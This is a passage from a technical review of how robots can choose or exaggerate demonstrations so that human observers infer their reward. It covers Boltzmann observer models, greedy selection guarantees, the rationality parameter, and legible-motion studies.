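Because margins accumulate, showing E1 18 times would raise the belief in θ* to 0.75, slightly more than showing E2 and E3 once each. Under this model, repeating an example can even raise the belief more than showing a new one. After E2 and E3, showing E3 again would raise the belief to 0.84, while showing E1 for the first time would raise it only to 0.76.

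Whether a repeated example should count as new evidence depends on why the observer is imprecise. If the observer thinks the robot acts noisily, seeing it make the same choice again is new evidence, provided the second example is a new attempt rather than a replay. If the observer overlooks small shortfalls in reward, a repeat helps only if the observer's tolerance varies between viewings.

The Boltzmann model can be adapted to people whose individual tolerances stay the same by assuming that tolerances follow an exponential distribution across people, with mean 1/λ. A wrong candidate survives only if the person's tolerance exceeds every margin so far, which has probability exp(−λ × largest margin). If these probabilities replace the usual weights, the belief in θ* stays at 0.356 however often the robot shows E1. E2 and E3 together still give 0.736, because each wrong candidate loses weight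 from only one of them. Since small margins could never add up to a large one, large margins would matter even more than under the usual weights.

The evidence from people is indirect. In the driving study, Huang found no correlation between the number of environments participants saw and how well they later recognized the car's behavior (r = 0.03). This does not support the idea that evidence simply adds up across examples, but the longer lessons also contained different examples, so the study did not isolate the effect of number. People also seem to need to see every type of behavior, which a sum of margins does not capture.

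In earlier work by Lee and colleagues, carefully selected demonstrations improved people's test performance on the concepts taught last but worsened it on those taught first, perhaps because the lesson had moved on too quickly. The Boltzmann model cannot produce this result, because in it a later example never undoes an earlier one. Their newer system tests the learner after each group of demonstrations, and responds to a wrong answer by showing the correct one and then another demonstration of the same point. This reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43 percent compared with a baseline. The result suggests that repeating a point can help, but this system does so because the learner may have missed it the first time.

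Using the margin also assumes that the observer thinks of the better route the robot would have taken under a wrong candidate. Narayan tried to make this comparison explicit by showing participants incorrect robot behavior and asking them to correct it. The results suggest that correcting the behavior, combined with explaining their reasoning aloud, helps people remember the robot's policy for longer. If so, people could learn different amounts from examples with the same margin, depending on whether the lesson is passive or active.

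### What greedy selection guarantees

Greedy selection picks each example for its immediate benefit, so it can fail when examples work well only in combination. Huang and colleagues claim that it is near-optimal for observers who start with a uniform prior and eliminate candidates outright, whether at the slightest regret or only beyond some tolerance. For such an observer, an example rules out the same candidates whenever it is shown, but other examples may already have eliminated some of them. Showing it later therefore never eliminates more candidates than showing it earlier, and may eliminate fewer.

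This kind of diminishing return is called submodularity. A function of a set is submodular if adding an item to a set never raises the function's value more than adding the same item to a subset of that set. If the function is also non-negative and never decreases as items are added, greedy selection of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best value possible with k items.

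The negative of the observer's total belief in the wrong candidates is not submodular if beliefs sum to 1, although Huang and colleagues say it has diminishing returns. Suppose there are two wrong candidates and each of two examples eliminates one of them. The first example raises the belief in θ* from 1/3 to 1/2, and the second raises it from 1/2 to 1, so the second gain is three times the first. Huang's later thesis uses the number of eliminated candidates instead, and the argument is correct for that number.

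Huang and colleagues do not extend the guarantee to the Boltzmann observer, but a similar argument works. Before rescaling, a wrong candidate with accumulated margin D(θ) has lost 1 − exp(−λD(θ)) of its original weight. The total weight removed from the wrong candidates is

F = Σ [1 − exp(−λD(θ))]

A new example with margin d against a candidate removes a further exp(−λD(θ)) × (1 − exp(−λd)) of that candidate's weight. This amount is never negative, so F never falls. It shrinks as D(θ) grows, so an example adds less to F the more the observer has already seen, which makes F submodular. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states the general rule that a concave function of a sum of non-negative numbers is submodular, and so is a sum of such functions.

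With N wrong candidates, the belief in θ* equals 1 / (1 + N − F), where F is the total weight the examples have removed from those candidates. The environment that raises this belief most also raises F most, so Huang's algorithm selects greedily on F without computing it. Its first k examples remove at least 63 percent as much weight as the best possible k examples would. A non-uniform prior only gives some candidates more weight in the sum, and the argument covers repeated examples if each showing counts as a separate item. The argument fails for the normalized likelihood, because an example can then lower the belief in θ*.

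The guarantee is much weaker for the belief itself. In the worked case, E3 raises the belief in θ* by 0.12 if it comes first and by 0.27 if it comes after E2, so belief can show increasing returns. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong candidates, and the best ten examples would reduce their combined weight from 1,000 to 1, bringing the observer's belief in θ* to 0.5. Greedy selection is guaranteed to remove only 63 percent as much weight, which could leave a weight of 369 and a belief of 0.003.

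A longer lesson raises the minimum that greedy selection guarantees. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) uses a more general form of the bound, in which ℓ greedy picks achieve at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/k) of what the best k items could. With 70 examples, greedy selection would bring the belief in this case to at least 0.34. Actual lessons may do far better than these minimums. With E1, E2 and E3, for instance, greedy selection finds the best possible pair.

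The guarantee also holds for an observer with a fixed tolerance, who gains nothing from repeats. The largest margin in a set of examples is submodular and never falls as the set grows. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) includes a proof that a non-decreasing concave function of any quantity with both properties is also submodular. Greedy selection is therefore reasonable whether or not people add up small margins, although it would pick different examples in each case.

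Brown and Niekum give the same ratio, 1 − 1/e, as a bound on the number of demonstrations their method needs to teach exact learners. But the ratio limits how far a fixed number of greedily picked examples can fall short of the best set of the same size. The number of greedy picks needed to cover every inequality can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

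### A soft learner in image classification

The argument for the Boltzmann observer closely follows one that Singla and colleagues made about teaching online workers to sort images, for example into butterflies and moths. They too doubted that people discard a hypothesis at the first contradiction. In their model, the learner holds one hypothesis at a time until an image contradicts it, then switches to another at random, favoring hypotheses that fit the images so far.

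Each time a hypothesis gets an image wrong, its weight is multiplied by

1 / (1 + exp(αm))

where m measures how far on the wrong side of its boundary the hypothesis places the image, and α plays the role of λ. An image that a wrong hypothesis places far on the wrong side therefore does the most damage to that hypothesis, much as a large-margin example does in the Boltzmann model. As α grows without limit, the learner becomes one who eliminates every contradicted hypothesis.

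The learner of Singla and colleagues at least halves the weight of a hypothesis for any mistake, however slight, whereas a Boltzmann observer barely reacts to a tiny regret. If the margins of E1, E2 and E3 were values of m, with α = 1, E1 would raise the Singla learner's belief in the truth to 0.51 and E2 only to 0.47, so that learner would do better with E1. An observer model that never rules anything out therefore favors large margins only if its penalty for a very small mistake is also close to zero.

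The two teaching goals also differ. Singla and colleagues weight each wrong hypothesis by the fraction of images it gets wrong, so belief in a nearly correct hypothesis does little harm. Huang's algorithm treats all wrong candidates alike. A mud penalty of 2.9 is considered as wrong as a penalty of 0, although it would lead an observer to almost the same predictions as the true penalty. Candidates like this have small margins in most environments, so they are among the last to lose weight. A low belief in θ* may therefore understate the observer's understanding.

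Singla and colleagues compared their greedy algorithm, STRICT, with random images and with a set-cover method that assumes an exact learner. STRICT began with images the simulated learner would find easy, then moved to harder ones, while the set-cover method began with hard ones. Nobody programmed this order into STRICT. It arises because clear-cut images remove the most weight at first, by exposing large mistakes in many hypotheses. Once those hypotheses have lost their weight, the remaining doubt is mostly about hypotheses that only subtler images can distinguish from the truth. The Boltzmann model tends to produce the same order for the same reason.

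About 1,600 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk took part in three tasks, which used images of artificial insects, butterflies and moths, and woodpeckers. In all three, workers taught by STRICT made fewer mistakes on new images than workers taught by the other methods. The advantage over the set-cover method was statistically significant for the insects (p = 0.05) and the woodpeckers (p = 0.002). The advantage over random images was significant for the insects (p = 0.05) but not quite for the woodpeckers (p = 0.07).

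These results support modeling people as soft learners, but they do not isolate the effect of large margins. STRICT chose different images as well as a different order, and the set-cover method switched to random images once its model wrongly indicated that the worker had learned the rule. The workers also guessed each label before seeing the correct one, which gave them practice that a passenger watching a car does not get.

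## How the rationality parameter changes the choice of examples

λ determines how large a regret must be for a Boltzmann observer to react strongly to it. A margin of 0.1 removes about a tenth of a wrong candidate's weight when λ = 1 and more than 99 percent when λ = 50. Changing λ can therefore change which examples the robot shows, as well as how many.

### Selection as a soft minimum

The observer's belief in θ* depends on the sum of exp(−λD(θ)) over the wrong candidates, where D(θ) is the total margin that the lesson has built up against θ. Taking the average instead of the sum, and then undoing the exponential, gives a quantity in the same units as the margins:

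S = −(1/λ) ln [average of exp(−λD(θ)) over the wrong candidates]

Let N be the number of candidates, this time including θ*. With a uniform prior, the belief in the true reward is

P(θ*) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−λS))

S is the single margin that, if it held against every wrong candidate, would produce the same belief in θ*. For a given λ, the belief rises exactly when S rises, so greedy selection picks the environment that raises S the most. In the delivery robot's worked case, E2 has a margin of 2 against candidate A and 0 against candidate B. With λ = 1, S is 0.57, so an example with a margin of 0.57 against both candidates would also bring the belief in θ* to 0.468.

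S is a soft minimum that lies between the smallest accumulated margin and the average one, and λ determines where. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies the same function as a way of training models. If each candidate's loss is the negative of its margin and λ is the "tilt", raising S is the same as lowering the tilted loss. Li and colleagues prove that the tilted loss equals the average loss when the tilt is zero and rises toward the largest single loss as the tilt grows, so S falls from the average margin toward the smallest as λ grows. They point out that a very high tilt makes a model fit every data point reasonably well but may make it fit many of them worse. Similarly, with a high λ, the robot gives up large margins against most candidates to get a small margin against all of them.

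According to the gradient formula, a small increase in the margin against one candidate raises S in proportion to that candidate's share of the observer's remaining doubt. After E2, with λ = 1, candidate B accounts for 88 percent of the doubt and A for 12 percent, so a small increase in the margin against B raises S about seven times as much as the same increase against A. With λ = 0.1, the shares are 55 and 45 percent, so it hardly matters which candidate the next example addresses. With λ = 5, B accounts for more than 99.99 percent of the doubt.

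### The two extremes

When λ is close to zero, the robot looks for the largest average margin and ignores how the margins are spread. Suppose there are 999 wrong candidates. An example with a margin of 1,000 against one of them and 0 against the rest has an average margin of 1.001, so the robot would choose it over an example with a margin of 1 against every candidate.

A very low λ also leads to repetition. The average margins of E1, E2 and E3 are 0.1, 1 and 0.75. With λ = 0.01, greedy selection shows E2 fifteen times before showing E3. A lesson limited to ten examples would therefore show the same two-action detour ten times, and the observer would never see the robot drive through mud to avoid a longer detour. The observer's belief in θ* would rise only from 0.333 to 0.355.

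When λ is very high, the smallest margin largely determines S. S can exceed that margin by at most ln(N − 1)/λ, which is 0.07 for 999 wrong candidates and λ = 100. An example with no margin against even one wrong candidate therefore has an S of at most 0.07, however large its other margins are. An example with a margin of 0.08 against every wrong candidate would score higher.

When every available example leaves some wrong candidates with no margin, a robot using a very high λ picks the example that leaves the fewest such candidates. The size of the other margins makes almost no difference. This matches the exact-inference observer, whose belief depends only on how many wrong candidates remain.

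### Where the choice switches

The table shows S after each of the three examples alone. It also shows the lesson that greedy selection, if allowed to repeat examples, would build to raise the belief in θ* to at least 0.9.

| λ | S after E1 | S after E2 | S after E3 | Greedy lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 34 examples, all E2 or E3 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.49 | E2 twice and E3 twice |
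| 5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | E2 and E3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | E1 three times |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | E1 once |

E1 has the same margin against both candidates, so its S stays at 0.1 whatever λ is. E2 has no margin against B, so its S falls toward zero as λ rises. At high λ, E2 leaves a total weight of almost exactly 1 on the wrong candidates, all of it on B, while E1 leaves 2 × exp(−0.1λ). These weights are equal when λ = 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. The robot shows E2 first below that value and E1 first above it. With λ = 50, E1 alone raises the belief in θ* to 0.987, compared with 0.5 for E2 alone.

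The switching point depends on what fraction of the wrong candidates the starker example eliminates. Suppose it practically eliminates a fraction f of them and has no margin against the rest, while the other example has a small margin ε against every wrong candidate. The robot prefers the other example once λ exceeds −ln(1 − f)/ε. With ε = 0.1, the switch happens at λ = 6.93 if the starker example eliminates half of the wrong candidates, at 23 if it eliminates 90 percent, and at 46 if it eliminates 99 percent.

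A low λ tends to produce long lessons made of examples with large margins, because each example changes the observer's beliefs only a little, and examples with small margins change them hardly at all. A high λ tends to produce short lessons made of examples with small margins, because even a tiny margin is enough to rule out a candidate reward, and a single environment can provide such a margin against every candidate.

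The number of examples does not always fall as λ rises. In the table, the greedy lesson grows from two examples at λ = 5 to three at λ = 10. At λ = 10, showing E2 and E3 once each would still bring the belief above 0.999. But greedy selection starts with E1, because E1 alone brings the belief to 0.58, while E2 or E3 alone would bring it only to 0.50. It then repeats E1, because that brings the belief to 0.79, while adding E2 would bring it only to 0.73.

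Greedy selection does worst just above the switching point, where showing E1 twice removes only 75 percent as much weight from the wrong candidates as showing E2 and E3. That is the lowest ratio possible under the submodularity guarantee for a lesson of two examples. The observer ends with a belief of 0.67 in the correct candidate instead of more than 0.999. The preference for E1 at these values of λ therefore comes partly from choosing one example at a time.

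### How many examples a lesson needs

The formula for the belief also gives the length of a lesson. Suppose every example has the same margin m against every wrong candidate. After n examples, each wrong candidate has an accumulated margin of nm, and the belief in θ* is 1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−λnm)). For this to reach a target of 1 − δ, the combined weight of the wrong candidates must fall to δ/(1 − δ). Solving for n gives

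n ≥ ln[(N − 1)(1 − δ)/δ] / (λm)

With 1,000 candidates, a target of 0.9 and λm = 1, the right-hand side is 9.1, so the lesson needs ten examples.

Real examples have different margins against different candidates, but the formula still gives a minimum lesson length because S can never exceed the average accumulated margin. If m is the largest average margin of any available example, no lesson with fewer than n examples can reach the target. In the worked case, m is 1, so with λ = 1 the observer needs at least three examples to reach 0.9. The greedy lesson takes four because it has to divide its examples between the two wrong candidates.

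The lesson lengthens only slowly as the number of candidates grows. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the minimum from 10 to 17, and changing the target from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 10 to 12. The parameter λ matters much more, because n is inversely proportional to it. Dividing λ by ten raises the minimum from 10 to 92, while multiplying λ by ten reduces the minimum to 1.

Singla and colleagues prove a related result for their image-sorting learner, but theirs sets an upper limit on the number of examples instead of a minimum. They assume that each hypothesis separates two classes of images with a flat boundary and that the teacher has enough images of every kind to choose from. Their algorithm then brings the learner's expected error below ε within 8 log²(2/ε) examples. This limit doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, partly because the teacher doesn't have to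 rule out hypotheses that are almost right.

Huang considers an observer who rules out a candidate only when its regret exceeds a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is too large, the observer rules out few candidates in most environments, and the belief in θ* stays low whichever examples the robot shows. If it is too small, some environments are so informative that the program stops after one or a few examples. Huang says similar reasoning applies to λ, where a low λ corresponds to a large tolerance. The formula gives the same pattern with 1,000 candidates, since ten examples raise the belief only to 0.003 when λm = 0.1, but a single example raises it above 0.9 when λm = 10. Huang expects people to learn from several examples, which rules out both extremes and guides the choice of λ.

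The exact-inference observer is the limiting case of a Boltzmann observer as λ grows, and it needed only one environment in the driving simulator. The soft minimum shows how large λ would have to be for a Boltzmann observer to learn as much from that environment. For instance, if the smallest margin were 0.001, a λ of about 9,100 would guarantee a belief of 0.9.

Huang tested seven sequences of examples, including one made of eight randomly drawn environments, on simulated learners. The exact-inference learner learned the true reward equally well from all seven, while the random sequence taught the other learners very little. A designer who assumes exact inference could therefore see no need to choose examples carefully.

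### Only λ times the reward scale matters

The parameter λ multiplies regret, so the effect of a given λ depends on the units of the reward. If the delivery robot's reward were measured in hundredths of a point, every regret would be 100 times as large, and λ = 0.01 would produce the same beliefs as λ = 1 does with points.

Researchers who infer rewards from behavior face the same ambiguity. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the rewards of players in competitive games, points out that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same number leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the commonly used model without a rationality coefficient λ implicitly sets it to 1. The units of the reward then still determine how strongly the model favors higher-reward behavior.

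A value of λ that suits one domain may therefore be badly wrong in another. In Huang's grid world, up to 10 points are at stake, and with λ = 1 the long walk around the grey squares brings the belief in θ* to 0.94. In the driving simulator, Huang scales the turning feature to run from 0 to 1 across all trajectories, and the true reward gives it a weight of −0.1. If a candidate reward gives turning the same weight, and the shown trajectory is worse than the candidate's best one only because it turns more, the regret is at most 0.1, so with λ = 1 the candidate would keep at least 90 percent of its weight in the belief.

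Notation can cause the same mistake. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a paper on teaching by demonstration, λ divides the value of an action instead of multiplying it, so a λ near zero describes an expert who always chooses the best action, and a very large λ describes one who acts at random. The paper calls λ an inverse temperature, but a parameter that divides the value is a temperature.

The scale of the weights also matters within a single set of candidates. A candidate's regret equals the length of its weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) multiplied by the regret under the same weights scaled to length 1. The observer therefore judges each candidate with an effective rationality parameter of λ times that length, so belief in a scaled-down copy of a wrong candidate falls more slowly than belief in the original.

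If the observer expects the robot to act noisily, the longer of two candidates with the same trade-offs could represent a robot that pursues them more reliably. The normalized likelihood would give that candidate credit for assigning a higher probability to the robot's behavior. The soft likelihood gives no such credit, so extra length can only lower the likelihood of a wrong candidate. If the imprecision is in the observer's perception instead, the observer has no obvious reason to judge the two candidates differently.

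One remedy is to scale every candidate reward to length 1. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), which groups trajectories by the reward and temperature that may have produced them, does this for a similar reason. It divides both the reward and the temperature by the reward's length, which fixes the scale without changing the behavior. A reward of zero cannot be scaled this way because its length is zero.

Scaling rewards to length 1 can itself create large differences between candidates. The true reward in the driving study has a length of about 64, nearly all of it from the weight on closeness to the other car. A candidate that ignores the other car but has the same other four weights has a length of about 1.1. Both penalize a change of speed equally before scaling, but afterward the second penalizes it 57 times as heavily, so the observer becomes much more sensitive to that candidate's regrets. The result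 also depends on the units of each feature, so a designer should compare the candidates' typical regrets before choosing a scale.

### Teaching in the limit of infinite λ

At infinite λ, the scale of a candidate no longer matters. Larian and colleagues start from a Boltzmann model but teach in this limit. They use the model to define four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, emergency stops and corrections. For each kind, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward or long-run value, multiplied by a rationality parameter β. As β approaches infinity, every piece of feedback reduces to one or more linear inequalities like those of Cakmak and Lopes, which require the preferred trajectory to earn at least as much as the rejected one.

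These inequalities show which trajectory is better but not by how much. With β = 1, a person comparing two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.1 would choose the better one only 52 percent of the time, so the choice would reveal very little about the reward. In the limit of infinite β, the same choice rules out every candidate reward that ranks the two trajectories the other way, just as it would if the rewards differed by 10.

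Larian and colleagues justify the limit by assuming an expert teacher, since β describes whoever gives the feedback. A robot that always acts optimally under its own reward fits this assumption. But if λ describes the observer's difficulty in comparing rewards, λ stays finite however well the robot acts, because the robot's skill does not make the observer better at comparing them.

In the delivery robot case, their method would probably start with E1, as the Boltzmann model does at high λ. Counting only the alternative routes described there, E1 provides two inequalities, one from the shorter line through the mud and one from the longer line, while E2 and E3 provide one each. The method would then add E2 and E3, because their inequalities involve different trade-offs.

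Larian and colleagues used learners that were programs running max-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for weights that make the preferred behavior beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Besides plain grid worlds, they tested the method on small worlds containing lava. There, it used 5.5 environments on average when teaching by demonstration and left the learners with almost no regret in new layouts. They leave noisy human feedback to future work, so these results do not show that people could learn from the same examples.

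Some lessons for people nevertheless rely on the same inequalities. Narayan converts each demonstration into a constraint on the reward weights and treats that constraint as a piece of knowledge for the learner to acquire, such as how a robot vacuum trades a longer path against keeping its distance from furniture. The constraint specifies the trade-off but not whether a person could see it in the demonstration.

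## Showing exaggerated instead of optimal behavior

A robot can choose the situations in which people see it only if it controls its surroundings. It usually does in a simulator, but often doesn't at a real table or on a real road. Huang notes that a robot without this control can still communicate by exaggerating its motion, and that a robot with it could both choose its environments and exaggerate. The driving study leaves out exaggeration for simplicity.

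An exaggerated trajectory gives up some reward under θ* in order to make θ* clearer. The true reward then has a regret of its own, d(θ*), and after one example the odds are

P(θ*) / P(θ) = (prior odds) × exp(λ [d(θ) − d(θ*)])

Suppose λ = 1 and the observer initially considers θ* and one rival equally likely. A trajectory that is optimal under θ* but 1 point short of optimal under the rival raises the observer's belief in θ* to 0.73. A trajectory that is 0.5 points short under θ* but 3 points short under the rival raises it to 0.92.

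The delivery robot could exaggerate where the detour around the mud takes four extra actions. Driving through is optimal there under the true reward θ*, but also under a rival in which mud is free, so it doesn't help the observer tell the two apart. Taking the detour loses 1 point under θ* and 4 under the rival, which raises the observer's belief in θ* from 0.5 to 0.95. But the detour is optimal if the mud penalty is 5.5 points. If the observer also considers that candidate and starts with equal beliefs in all three, the detour lowers the belief in θ* from 0.33 to 0.27 and raises the belief in the 5.5-point penalty to 0.72.

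An exact-inference observer would do even worse. It would rule out the true reward, under which the detour is suboptimal, and become certain that the mud penalty is 5.5 points. Exaggeration therefore works only on a soft observer. A Boltzmann observer with a very high λ behaves like an exact-inference observer when the robot acts optimally, but not when it exaggerates. If the only alternative to θ* were a reward with no mud penalty, the Boltzmann observer's belief in θ* would approach 1 as λ grows, while the exact-inference observer would rule out both rewards.

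### Exaggeration without limit

In a given environment, the best reward attainable under each candidate is fixed, so the difference in regrets can be written as

d(θ) − d(θ*) = R(ξ; θ*) − R(ξ; θ) + constant

With a single rival, the robot convinces the observer most by taking the trajectory with the largest gap between the two rewards, however bad that trajectory is under θ*. Suppose θ* subtracts 3 points for each entry into mud, the rival subtracts 5.5, and both penalize actions equally. Each entry then adds 2.5 to the gap. With λ = 1, ten pointless trips through the mud would multiply the odds in favor of θ* by about 70 billion. A person watching would more likely conclude that the robot is rewarded for entering mud or has broken down.

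Changing λ does not help, because it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Normalization does not help either, because it adds a factor that is the same for every trajectory in the environment. Having the observer consider more alternative rewards can help. If one of them has no penalty for mud, each extra trip counts in favor of that candidate, which gives the robot a reason to stop.

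### Legible motion

Researchers had the same problem when trying to make a robot's goal easy to recognize. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) call a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal, and predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. When a robot hand reaches for the right-hand one of two nearby objects, the straight path is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either object. Swinging out to the right is less predictable but more legible.

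Their observer compares goals instead of rewards. For each goal, the observer adds the cost of the motion so far to the cost of the lowest-cost path from there to the goal, then subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start. The goal's weight is exp(−extra cost), which is the soft likelihood with λ = 1. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) derives this weight from a normalized distribution over trajectories. With a quadratic cost, the normalizing terms leave the same constant for every goal, so it cancels. The legibility score is the observer's average belief in the true goal over the motion, with earlier moments weighted more.

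The planner starts from the direct reach and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. These adjustments produce the outward curve without anyone programming the planner to exaggerate. For two goals and a cost based on squared speed, Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the curve can grow without limit, because moving the hand farther in the direction from the wrong object toward the right one always raises the score. With three objects in a row and the middle one as the goal, the direct reach is the most legible, since a curve to either side would suggest another object.

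Their remedy is a limit on the total cost of the motion:

C[ξ] ≤ β

Here β is the maximum cost of a path, not a rationality parameter. Because the lowest-cost path to the true goal has a fixed cost, this limit also caps the regret under the true goal at β minus that fixed cost. If the regret cap were 1 point, the delivery robot could still make the four-action detour but could not drive back and forth through the mud.

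To find a suitable limit, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people slow videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals and asked them to stop the video once they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. Each of the 297 participants saw either the direct path or one of six exaggerated paths, with β doubling from 10 to 320. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they were given. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one. The average score peaked at 40 and did not drop significantly after that, but at high values people either guessed at the start or waited until the end.

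A second study therefore showed 90 people only the first half of the motion. They were more confident in the right goal at β = 40 than with the direct path or at β = 320. At β = 320, they believed significantly more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal.

The observer model cannot conclude that the robot is pursuing none of the listed goals, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one hides how badly every goal explains the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that their limit keeps the planner away from such motions but does not correct the model. One possible correction is to add the zero reward to the candidates. Every trajectory has zero regret under it, so it becomes more credible relative to θ* whenever the trajectory has regret under θ*. In the earlier example with one rival, if the observer initially finds the zero reward a tenth as credible as each of the other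 two, the optimal trajectory gives a belief in θ* of 0.68 and the exaggerated one gives 0.80. But a trajectory with a regret of 5 under θ* and 10 under the rival gives only 0.06, compared with 0.99 without the zero reward.

A cost limit also requires knowing which motions people consider costly. In a study with 432 participants, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a direct reach matched people's expectations better than a legible one for a dot, but not for HERB, a two-armed robot. They then asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each imagined a different motion. One thought the hand was too big to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

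The legibility score is still used, for instance in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability separately, because exaggeration can raise legibility while lowering predictability.

### Weighing clarity against reward

According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), one of the ways in which methods for legible motion differ is how they trade legibility against efficiency. Instead of setting a limit, a demonstrator can put a price on clarity. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, model a demonstrator who maximizes

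reward earned + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the truth)

where κ is the number of points that complete certainty would be worth to the demonstrator, starting from no belief at all. Belief can rise by at most 1, so without discounting, exaggeration can never cost more than κ points. In the example with one rival, the exaggerated trajectory costs 0.5 points and produces a belief 0.19 higher than the optimal one does. It is worthwhile if κ is above about 2.6.

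*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead derives the value of teaching from what the learner does afterward. It reverses the roles, with a person demonstrating and a robot learning. In its example, the person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples would earn the most immediately, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns 0.02 less at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

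The same work compares the two kinds of demonstration in simulated navigation tasks with 500 random sets of reward weights. In its example, a demonstrator who only maximized reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, while one who took the learner into account visited both good areas. Across the simulations, learners inferred the reward more accurately from the second kind of demonstration and earned more reward by acting on what they had inferred.

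These instructive demonstrations worked best when the learner had an intermediate λ. At a very low λ, the learner treats the demonstrations as random and learns nothing. At a very high λ, it assumes near-perfect behavior, and because many rewards share the same optimal trajectory, the demonstrator can't show the learner which of them is correct.

### How people demonstrate when they teach

*Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared in 2016, examines whether people change their behavior when they want someone to learn from it. Its model begins with a person who simply does the task, choosing actions with Boltzmann probabilities, and an observer who infers the reward from them. A teacher anticipates this inference and chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to

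P(θ* | ξ)^α

When α = 0, the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows, the teacher increasingly favors the most convincing trajectory. The formula does not include the teacher's own reward. Instead, the model limits exaggeration by considering only trajectories that are within a maximum length and that someone doing one of the candidate tasks would take with at least a minimum probability.

Teaching a goal doesn't always require a suboptimal route. *Showing versus Doing* proves this for a small grid with two goals, X and Y, and two equally short routes to X. A slightly noisy person heading for Y is more likely to end up at X by the inner route than by the outer one, so the outer route is better evidence that someone is heading for X.

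The first experiment used a grid with three goals and data from 59 participants. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, participants showing a partner entered from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task (p < 0.001). They did so even though entering from any side would have identified the goal. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but participants showing a partner changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for those just doing the task (p = 0.03).

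The second experiment is closer to teaching a reward. Its 58 participants crossed a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible rewards. Half of the participants just did the task. The others knew that someone else would watch their path and apply what they learned to a different grid. Both groups knew which colors were safe.

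| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.01). People showing the task walked through several safe colors and looped back and forth between them, yet the two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80). A reviewer of an earlier version of *Showing versus Doing* pointed out that these detours aren't suboptimal, because longer paths over safe tiles carry no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people add informative behavior when it doesn't reduce their reward, but it didn't measure how much reward they would give up to teach.

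A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the reward weights that make the demonstrations most likely, without accounting for any intent to teach. It still came closer to the true reward when it learned from demonstrations meant to teach than from ones meant only to do the task. This held for both human and simulated demonstrations.

Ho and colleagues presented the 464 human demonstrations from the second experiment to new participants, who judged which colors were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task as when they had only been doing it. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) later analyzed the demonstrators and found that a model without an observer adequately explained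 the behavior of people doing the task, but not of those showing it.

### A goal the robot cannot reach

Huang uses exaggeration in a second grid world, where the robot cannot reach any goal. The two blue squares have the same rewards as in the first grid world, but a barrier of grey squares blocks the way. The observer doesn't know which goal is worth more, whether the robot can cross grey squares, or whether its power will last one to ten steps or forever, which makes 44 candidates.

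Huang scores each step by how good the action would be under a candidate and whether the resulting move would be possible. A poor action only makes the candidate less likely, but an impossible move rules it out. For example, a robot that moves on its eleventh step cannot have started with only enough power for ten.

Because the robot can't reach a goal, every trajectory gets zero reward under the true candidate, so the robot has no reason to move. Huang therefore adds an assumption about how people interpret its movements. In one version, the observer believes the robot gets a small reward for being near a valuable goal. In the other, the observer looks at where the robot's path is pointing.

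Searching for the trajectory that most raises the observer's belief in the true candidate produces similar behavior in both versions. The robot goes to the corner nearest the dark blue square and moves back and forth there, which indicates both its goal and the barrier in its way. Huang reports two such trajectories for each version, one that brings the belief above 0.75 and another above 0.95. As with the safe tiles, the extra movement does not lower the task reward.

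Huang later adapted this behavior for a robot arm that cannot complete a task, such as lifting something too heavy. The arm performs the task until it fails, then imitates a successful attempt as closely as its limits allow, and repeats this motion twice for emphasis.

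## How the rationality parameter is set, and what a wrong value costs

A robot plans for an observer with a particular rationality parameter λ, which the designer must set, whether it chooses the situations in which people see it or exaggerates its motion. The easiest option is to use a conventional value. The designer can also look for a value that leads to reasonable lessons, or fit λ to the judgments of people who have watched an agent act.

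### Conventional values

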